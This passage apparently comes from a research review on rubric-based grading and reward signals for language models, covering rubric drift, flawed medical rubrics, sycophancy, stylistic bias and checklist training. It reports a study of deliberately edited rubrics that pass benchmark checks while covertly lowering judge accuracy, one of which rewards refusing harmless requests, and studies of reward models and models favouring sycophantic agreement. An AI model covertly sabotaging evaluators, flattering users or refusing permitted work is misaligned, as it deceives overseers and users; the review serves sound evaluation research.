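Drift can be caused deliberately as well as by careless review. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) searched for rubric edits that would keep a judge accurate on one set of human preferences, the benchmark, while making it less accurate on another, the target. The rubrics were written guidelines for choosing the better of two answers, so the judge gave one preference per pair rather than a verdict on each criterion. The researchers showed the model editing the rubric some target cases that the judge had decided correctly, but presented them as mistakes, so the model edited the rubric as if to improve it.

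The table gives the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-14B, on the target sets. On the benchmarks, the harmful edits changed its accuracy by less than one point for helpfulness and raised it by about two points for harmlessness.

| Benchmark and target | Original rubric | Tuned on the benchmark only | Edited to cause drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
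| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The largest fall, 27.9 points, came from a deliberate search, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary editing goes wrong. The third column is better evidence, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4. The harmful edits were hard to spot, and in blind comparisons both people and AI models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One edited rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest response, which sounds prudent but leads a judge to favor refusals of harmless requests.

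Checking the edited rubric on a second benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point fall, and a majority vote of three judges reduced it only to 25.7 points. The drift also carried over into training. Ding and colleagues trained models on preferences from the original and the edited rubrics, and a separate AI judge preferred the edited-rubric model's answers to the target questions only 40% to 42% of the time.

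## When experts reject the rubric

Experts can dispute a grade because they disagree about whether the answer meets a criterion, whether the criterion is right, or whether the rubric leaves out something that matters. The HealthBench doctors disagreed about whether answers met the criteria. Marking a criterion as met or not met gave them no way to say that it was wrong or that another one was missing.

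### What an endorsement covers

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Other experts then reviewed whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the question, and marked "agree" 93.9% of the time.

The average rubric has 17.6 criteria, so that rate works out to about one rejected criterion per rubric. If the rejections were spread randomly, about a third of rubrics would contain none. An expert could have marked "disagree" for anything from a legal error to clumsy wording.

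The 93.9% figure covers only opinions about criteria already in the rubric, so it doesn't measure whether any are missing. Suppose a tenant asks how to fight an eviction, and the rubric has ten accurate, relevant criteria but none about the deadline for responding. A reviewer could agree with all ten, and an answer with the wrong deadline could still get full marks. PRBench instructed rubric authors to cover every aspect of a perfect response and had a second expert review and edit each author's work, which may have caught some omissions.

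Experts who accept a criterion may also apply it differently. When two experts graded answers to 101 of the questions, their verdicts had a kappa of only 0.589.

### Criteria that specialists overturned

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. A language model translated the criteria and proposed changes, a specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each one, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The researchers also kept a version that was only translated. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so an AI judge could apply both rubrics to the same answers from 18 models.

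One of these conversations is about acute chest pain. The original was in Brazilian Portuguese, and a criterion worth 9 points required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers, three from each model, met that criterion in the translated rubric. The specialists' version required 119, Japan's ambulance number, and 48 of the same 54 answers met it. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number. The translated rubric also penalised answers that didn't tell the user to take aspirin. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the revised one, although only 4 of its 25 verdicts changed.

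The criterion about emergency numbers was right for Brazil but wrong for Japan, so its author had made no medical mistake. Other faults were in the original rubrics. One criterion took 8 points from answers that gave desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric awarded 7 points for advising someone to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice, because several physicians had written its criteria and nobody had reconciled them. An answer that recommended stopping would therefore score 3 points lower than one that ignored the issue.

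Hisada and colleagues attribute over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control to the original rubrics, but such faults affected a smaller share of all the criteria. Language models classified the changes to 58 of about 1,020 criteria as general improvements, including about 20 medical corrections, but their classifications differed for another 148.

When the wording of a criterion changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded the same answers against unchanged criteria. Yet the models' average score rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.817). A faulty rubric can therefore rank models fairly well while misgrading individual answers.

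The specialists deleted 18 criteria and added only 10. They were revising an existing list, so they may have paid more attention to the criteria on it than to any that were missing.

*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes similar mismatches when researchers used HealthBench to grade Myna Bolo, a chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. The criteria assumed laws, diets and ways of paying for care that differed from those of the chatbot's users. The researchers also found that users preferred brief next steps and warning signs to detailed guidelines. A good short answer could lose points under a rubric that rewards thoroughness, much as experienced doctors lost points on one psychiatric checklist.

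### Expert opinion and guidelines

The Japanese revisions replaced one group of doctors' judgment with another's. Mutisya and colleagues (2025), who are Kenyan researchers, object to relying on doctors' judgment. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they argue that HealthBench rests on expert opinion instead of stronger forms of evidence, neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western medical practice. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not run it. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark with criteria generated from guidelines, adds that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another.

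A later OpenAI benchmark, HealthBench Professional, allows a partial test. It has 1,135 criteria for grading answers to clinicians' own chatbot conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares these criteria with authoritative guidelines. Of the 985 that concern medicine, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline. Guidelines did not address 67, contradicted 28 and reported a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. A language model did the matching, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3% after checking by hand.

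On this benchmark, the doctors' opinions mostly agreed with the guidelines. The result may not hold for the original HealthBench. It also doesn't address the complaint about tropical diseases, which is about questions and criteria that nobody wrote.

Guidelines don't settle which standard to use, either, because they differ by country and are revised over time. The Japanese specialists replaced American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones, and the Japanese guidelines have a 2025 edition. *Beyond the Rubric* therefore recommends checks that specify a region and a date.

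A criterion can also be medically sound and still be a poor way to grade. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five AI judges to look for faults in the same 1,135 criteria. A majority of the judges called 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or too rigid, and called the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations incomplete. These rates are hard to trust because the judges barely agreed on which criteria had which fault (average kappas ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 across faults) and no clinician checked their verdicts. Models also tend to propose more requirements than a task needs, as Opus did when it reviewed the security rubrics.

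Dixit and Hosseini's firmer result concerns criteria that bundle several requirements. If a criterion asks for "at least one of the following", an answer with a single item gets all the points. When they split these criteria into equally weighted parts and regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. Neither change altered the ranking of six models. The original authors may have wanted the all-or-nothing scoring. Dixit and Hosseini accept that only clinicians can judge which version better reflects the quality of an answer.

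### Two rubrics for the same hypotheses

Sometimes every criterion is reasonable but the rubric measures the wrong skill. *OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on figures from cell-biology papers. Some questions asked for a testable hypothesis that fits the evidence, but the rubric for these questions graded critique. Its criteria covered competing explanations, reasons for rejecting them and limits of the evidence, even though the questions did not necessarily ask for these.

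In a pilot, two annotators scored three models' answers to 24 of these questions, 72 answers in total, with both a version of the original rubric and a new one. The new rubric covered whether the answer described the observations faithfully, whether the hypothesis was plausible, and whether it was specific enough for an experiment to refute. Agreement between the annotators, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.466 with the original rubric and 0.767 with the new one.

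Under the new rubric, the strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, gained 0.80 points on a five-point scale from one annotator and 1.75 from the other. Their averages for it were then nearly equal, at 4.75 and 4.83, so they must have been almost a point apart before. The annotators may have disagreed about how heavily to penalise a model for omitting arguments nobody had asked for. The ranking of the three models did not change, but Li and colleagues concluded that the earlier totals were "rubric-sensitive" and not a pure measure of the ability to propose hypotheses.

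A small test on four questions suggests that the new rubric is more accurate, which better agreement alone doesn't prove. Inserting an error about the observations lowered the total by one point with one annotator and two with the other, while rhetorical padding added at most 0.25. The paper describes the annotators as cell biologists at PhD level but also gives a temperature setting for the scoring. Temperature is a language model setting, so it is unclear how much of the grading people did.

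### Errors that no criterion mentions

A reader can at least see a wrong criterion, but a missing one is harder to notice. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested what rubrics miss by inserting hallucinations (convincing but false statements) into medical answers and checking whether the scores fell.

For the HealthBench test, OpenAI's o3 answered 500 questions. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could apply to each answer, and a further model inserted one error and changed as little else as possible. A program limited the size of the edit, and an AI judge confirmed that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. The errors were chosen without reference to the rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, then examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers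 per pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management.

An AI judge scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric. The researchers repeated the test on HealthBench Professional and on LiveMedBench, whose criteria are written by a language model.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Version with the error scored higher |
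|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench, so its rubrics have fewer chances to mention the altered fact.

The type of error made a large difference. These are some of the HealthBench results:

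| Error inserted | Original scored higher | Tie | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
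| Wrong threshold, such as a blood-pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

For doses, thresholds and invented evidence, the original answer did not score higher on the rubrics significantly more often than chance. Yet the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that errors in doses and thresholds could change a patient's care. The rubrics were probably unreliable here because a rubric author can foresee that an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but not every number a chatbot might get wrong.

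Criteria written for a particular question worked better than generic ones shared across questions. Farrow and colleagues measured the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so chance is 0.5. The share was 0.61 for question-specific criteria and 0.54 for generic ones. A generic criterion, such as one requiring medical accuracy, leaves the judge to find the error unaided, much as a holistic rating does. A specific criterion helps only if it states the fact that has changed. In a separate test of paired correct and false medical answers, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics raised the share of ties among the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

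Adding criteria against known types of error caught some of the errors the rubrics had missed. With a criterion against invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of the fabrications, but it also often flagged real studies, especially ones published after its training data ended. The researchers also used web search to check each claim in 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. This flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were false.

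Farrow and colleagues did not collect preferences between the two versions, so their results don't show whether holistic ratings would have caught more. A doctor might spot a hundredfold overdose that no criterion mentions, but a rater without medical training might miss it.

### Mistakes in the reference

Rubric writers often work from a reference answer, and its mistakes can become criteria. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, found such mistakes in SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark that compares AI models' work on business spreadsheets with reference workbooks. They had a language model write a rubric for each task, then revised it if attempts by three models suggested it was faulty. AI reviewers examined 19 of these revisions and judged the reference workbook wrong on 11 of the tasks.

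The proportion is high partly because the researchers reviewed tasks where the models' attempts had already raised doubts. Eleven errors among all 259 tasks in the study would be about 4%, though there may be undiscovered errors. Human experts did not confirm the reviewers' judgments.

In one case that can be checked from the cells themselves, a task asked models to audit a workbook for a leveraged buyout, a company purchase financed largely by debt. The faults to fix included typed-in values that should have been formulas. The reference workbook left one rate as the typed value 0.053. A model replaced it with a link to a cell that adds 0.018 and 0.035, which gives the same rate and does what the task asked. The benchmark's checker counted this as one of 46 unwanted changes and failed the work, though the other 45 would have been enough to fail it. A rubric that accepted equivalent links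 gave the same work full marks.

Comparing attempts can also expose missing criteria. In an invented example from Hasanbeig and colleagues, a user asks for a column of totals. One model writes formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update when the data change. A rubric that checks only for the column and the right totals gives both the same score. Someone could easily miss this gap when reading the rubric alone, though it is obvious when the two spreadsheets are compared.

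### Correcting a rubric

Defenders of rubrics can accept all this evidence and reply that a flawed written criterion can be found and corrected. Anyone reading the HealthBench rubric that both rewards and penalises stopping a medicine can see the contradiction. Hisada and colleagues published their physicians' reasons for each revision, so other doctors can dispute those too.

The reason for a preference is usually harder to recover. If a rater preferred an answer with the wrong emergency number, the record would normally show only the choice, unless the researchers had asked for an explanation. Akyürek and colleagues similarly criticize preference rankings as coarse and difficult to interpret.

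Correction takes scarce expertise, though. Hisada and colleagues needed eight physicians for 79 conversations, less than 2% of HealthBench, even though a language model drafted most of the changes and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Correction can also introduce new faults. Hasanbeig and colleagues had reviewers audit 19 revisions, and the reviewers judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. One harmful revision accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

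Omissions are the hardest rubric faults to fix, because someone has to notice the missing fact before writing a criterion for it. A rater giving a holistic preference can mark an answer down for an unexpected error on first seeing it, even if they don't record why.

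## Sycophancy, stereotypes and style in rubric-based rewards

Raters can also prefer an answer for bad reasons, such as that it agrees with the user, fits a stereotype or looks impressive, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward the same qualities. A rubric could limit this by including a criterion for the unwanted quality, which would show how much it affects the score, or by leaving the quality out of the criteria, which would make it harder for the score to depend on it.

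### Agreement with the user in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in hh-rlhf, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and used the features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

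"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's mistake over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects a preference for detail. The test was also deliberately hard, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access made the same kind of error, more often as the misconceptions got harder.

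Newer reward models are still sycophantic. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Five reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest did worst, but a much newer one reached 58%. The researchers tried editing the models' internal representations, but couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

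Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated those cases from ones where the user was right. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

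| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preferences came from crowd workers in hh-rlhf, users of a public website in Chatbot Arena, and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers being compared were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, since it appeared where the user was right, but Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral views. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement in general from cases where agreement was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these preferences, so they can't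 tell how often that happens.

### A rubric with fitted weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria. The experiments used 89 of these, mostly ones on which candidate answers differed enough to be informative.

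The researchers worked with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded candidate answers on the criteria. It also read the whole constitution and ranked the same answers by repeatedly picking the best one left, which is a holistic AI judgment. The researchers then looked for the weights that best reproduced the rankings. If g₁ to g₈₉ are an answer's scores on the criteria and β₁ to β₈₉ are the weights, its reward is

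r = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β₈₉g₈₉.

The probability that answer A comes first is

exp(r(A)) / (the sum of exp(r) over all the candidates),

and the same formula applies to the remaining answers for second place and so on. With only two candidates, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The author of this rubric therefore chose the criteria, but the preferences of an AI judge determined how much each one counted.

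### Scoring sycophancy with the user's opinion removed

A grader can't reliably recognise sycophancy from the answer alone, because praise for a poem may be either flattery or an honest opinion. The first version of the sycophancy criterion looked for features such as praising language. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a comparison that has three steps:

1. The grader rewrites the user's message to remove any sign of what the user wants to hear, but leaves the poem itself unchanged.
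2. A fresh copy of the model answers the rewritten message.
3. The grader compares the two answers and reports whether the original moved toward the user's wishes or away from them, and how far on a scale from 0 to 4.

Suppose a user says they dislike a poem and the model rates it 2 out of 5, but a fresh copy that isn't shown the user's opinion rates it 4. The model moved toward the user, so the answer gets a sycophancy score above zero. If the model had rated the poem 5, it would have moved away from the user, which counts under a separate criterion called performative independence. Changes in tone, length or wording don't count. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which Gaebler and colleagues cite as a precedent, made a similar comparison and found that models tended to soften or withhold negative judgments when replying to the user.

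For Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised an answer's reward even though the constitution Gemma had read before ranking discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Splitting the grade into criteria exposed Gemma's bias as a number the researchers could change, but did not remove it. The sign of a single weight should be read with some caution, because a fitted model can attribute one criterion's effect to another when they overlap.

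The researchers then subtracted a penalty for movement in either direction. For each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions, they had five reviews, one written to justify each rating from 1 to 5. They selected the review with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. They then tested the model by asking it to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it.

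Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The improvement carried over to written arguments, which the training had left out. At the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in the comparison models, but it never closed completely. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to grading errors, since a sycophantic review can still win if the grader scores its sycophancy too low.

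A smaller gap shows that the ratings depend less on the user's opinion, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. A model that gave every mathematical solution 3 out of 5 would have no gap. Gaebler and colleagues didn't train an ordinary reward model for comparison, so their test can't show that a rubric reduces sycophancy more than preferences do. An AI judge giving a single overall score might also have detected the sycophancy if it had seen the answer to the neutral question. In Lin's exam experiment, the official answer helped graders more than the criteria did, and the answer to the neutral question may also be more useful than the rubric here.

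The training method also limited the model's chances to exploit the grader's mistakes, because the researchers scored a fixed set of candidates once and trained on the winners. Continuous optimisation gives a model many more chances, because the model keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores.

Adjustable weights can add a bias as easily as remove one. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered it on liberal ones, all three models moved to the right, including on political topics they had not been trained on. A company that wanted a more flattering chatbot could likewise increase the reward for sycophancy.

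### Rubrics that reward agreement under another name

Inspecting the weight on sycophancy only helps if the rubric has a criterion for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rubrics that stress a single value, such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. Claude Opus wrote them from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

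The researchers chose 20 values and used two rubrics for each, one rewarding the value and the other rewarding its opposite. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics. An AI judge scored new answers throughout training, so the optimisation was continuous, unlike in the Gaebler experiments. The researchers then measured how often the model endorsed claims it should have challenged.

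| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

The rubric stressing the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. The average difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. About two-thirds of the final difference came from agreement rising above its level under the neutral judge. Supportiveness had the largest difference, 5.98 points. Its rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge them.

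The researchers had searched a list of 3,602 values for the ones most likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, so these values were not typical. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that training with a well-intentioned rubric can make a model sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice. It compares rubrics with each other and with a neutral AI judge, and includes no reward model trained on human preferences.

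### Gender stereotypes in the labels

The Gaebler study compares types of reward in its test of gender bias. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed only the name and pronouns in the description, then measured how often the recommendation matched the stereotype. A model that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

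They added controlled amounts of bias to the preference labels. They reversed a label with probability q if it favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, so the labels were unchanged at q = 0 and all favoured the stereotype at q = 1. They used the altered labels to train five ordinary reward models and to refit the rubric's weights. They then used each reward to select answers for training a language model.

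As q rose, language models trained with the ordinary reward models made substantially more stereotyped job recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The same difference appeared when the models recommended films to men and women, although none of the training concerned films. Results were similar for all three base models.

This is probably because no criterion in the rubric directly represented the stereotype. The discrimination criterion measures how much an answer changes when information about the person's gender is removed, but not which gender benefits. Changing that criterion's weight can reward or penalise unequal treatment, but it can't specifically reward recommending nursing to women and carpentry to men. The bias could still enter through other criteria that correlate with stereotyped answers, but little of it did in this test.

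However, the two kinds of reward did not learn from the same data. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job preferences, all subject to the added bias. The rubric's weights were fitted to 200 of those preferences plus about 600 unaltered rankings from the study's other experiments, and adding the unaltered rankings may have diluted the bias. Fitting the rubric and the reward models to identical data would show how much of the protection comes from the criteria.

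The limit on what a rubric can learn can also keep it from penalising real errors. If doctors consistently rejected answers with a wrong dose, an ordinary reward model might learn to penalise wrong doses. A rubric with no relevant criterion, like the many HealthBench rubrics that missed altered doses, could learn this only indirectly, if at all.

### Length and formatting

Controlled tests of stylistic bias change how an answer looks but keep its content the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. Other pairs had a short answer and a version about 2.8 times as long, with mostly filler added. Each bias score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred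 the other, so a score of 0 means no overall preference.

The last four columns show whether a rubric helps by comparing how often each judge made the expected choice with a plain request for a preference and with a prompt that also asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. For MT-Bench, the expected choice is the human vote. In some LLMBar pairs, the worse answer has superficially appealing features.

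| Judge | Markdown bias | Length bias | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, rubric | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
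| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 64.0% | 73.4% | 71.9% |

The model judges prefer markdown more than its readability would explain. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Their preferences on length varied much more, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. All five are older models, so current judges may behave differently.

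Adding the rubric raised average accuracy by about one point on MT-Bench and lowered it by about 1.4 points on LLMBar. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some judges more than the rubric did. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar to 87.0% and cut its markdown bias from 0.68 to 0.49. When Soumik combined the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and showed each pair in both orders, Claude's markdown bias was 0.73, slightly higher than with the plain prompt. None of the methods reduced length bias in every judge. In all these tests the judge gave its preference separately, and that preference didn't have to match its scores on the criteria, so the results might differ if the scores decided the winner.

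Reward models can also be biased against length. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 words, and then with the same correct answers padded to about 480 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often at either length. The oldest model chose the shorter correct answer no more often than chance but often chose the padded one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

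The reward models were also biased against admitting doubt. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This penalty could teach a language model to sound confident even when it has reason to doubt its answer.

These biases can also be reduced without rubrics. Fein and colleagues estimated which direction in a reward model's internal activity corresponded to length, then removed that direction. This reduced the length bias with little loss of general accuracy. When they used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing a stylistic bias may do little to make the chosen answers more correct.

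The strongest result in favour of rubrics comes from *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to compare two answers and write a short rubric based on the differences. An AI judge then used the rubric to choose between the answers. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs designed partly to measure resistance to length bias, the same 8-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 74.7% of the time without a rubric and 86.1% with one. With rubrics from a model trained without the detailed comparison step, accuracy was only 75.0%, so almost all of the benefit came from how the researchers produced the criteria rather than from having a rubric.

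The rubric-guided judge scored 81.1% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 54.3%. But a model that reasons in writing without a rubric scored 76.1%, and an earlier rubric-based model scored 71.9%. Much of the judge's advantage over ordinary reward models may therefore come from written reasoning.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how a rubric can replace one stylistic preference with another. A user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a complete paragraph, and the other was a long, heavily formatted report that broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chose the report. The rubric required a complete answer, which is a fair reason to mark the report down, but it also banned headings and bullet points that the user hadn't requested. The model that wrote the rubric had seen both answers,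 so it could have written criteria to suit the one it already favoured.

None of these studies changes only an answer's length or formatting and then compares a grader's total rubric score with the same grader's holistic preference, so it is unclear how much stylistic bias remains when the criteria alone determine the score. A rubric that lists many points to mention could even create a bias toward longer answers, because they have more chances to meet the criteria, and some models do write longer answers after training on rubrics.

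Rubrics also introduce their own biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the possible scores in a rubric changed which answer ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), giving judges a rubric or a reference answer improved their accuracy on ordinary samples but reduced it on samples altered to exploit their biases. Some judges also showed the halo effect that separate criteria are supposed to prevent. They gave similar scores on every criterion even when an answer was clearly weaker on one, especially in creative writing.

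## Training on rubrics compared with reward models and single scores

A grader's biases matter most when people use its grades to train a model. To compare rubrics with holistic ratings as training signals, researchers can train copies of one model on the same questions, change only the source of the grades, and test the resulting models. Two experiments from 2025 did this with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. One compared checklists with reward models and with a single score from the same AI judge. The other compared rubrics with an AI judge's scores from 1 to 10. Neither collected new human preferences, so the reward models are the closest stand-in for them.

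### Checklists and reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model write checklists for 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. The large model first read answers of varying quality from smaller models, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored each answer 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the program's result with the large model's score. They labeled the answer with the higher weighted average "chosen" and the other "rejected".

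They then trained the small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log sigmoid(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(p/p₀) in place of a reward model's score. Only the winner's identity enters the formula, not its margin, so a grader affects training through its labels and through the pairs that researchers decide to keep. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item.

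For comparison, they labelled pairs with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap in reward. They also had the 72-billion-parameter judge give each answer one overall score, using almost the same prompt without the checklist and again averaging 25 attempts. In the last variant, the judge rated four general qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), in effect a short, fixed rubric.

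| Source of the labels | FollowBench | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 70.3 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Same judge, four general qualities | unclear | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
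| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The FollowBench column gives the hard satisfaction rate, the percentage of answers that satisfy every constraint in the request. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, and InFoBench counts the requirements an answer meets. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4, and the figure is how often the model wins. (One FollowBench entry is unclear because the published results for the four qualities are identical to the single-score results at the three hardest levels, and don't match their own stated average.)

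Checklists were the only source of labels that improved all five results. But Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. About half of its AlpacaEval lead came from length, since correcting for length cuts the lead from 8.6 points to 4.4.

The comparison with the judge's overall score bears most directly on decomposition because the same model did the judging. Checklists did better on every test, by 5.0 points on FollowBench, but they also had help that the overall score lacked. Without the programs, the checklist method's FollowBench result fell from 75.3 to 73.8. When the large model wrote checklists from the request alone, without first reading sample answers, the result was 72.8, only 2.5 points above the overall score. On IFEval, the four published measures for these simpler checklists average 75.8, barely above the overall score's 75.2 and below the untrained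 model's average. So perhaps half of the advantage on FollowBench came from splitting the grade, and the rest from knowing in advance how answers tend to fail.

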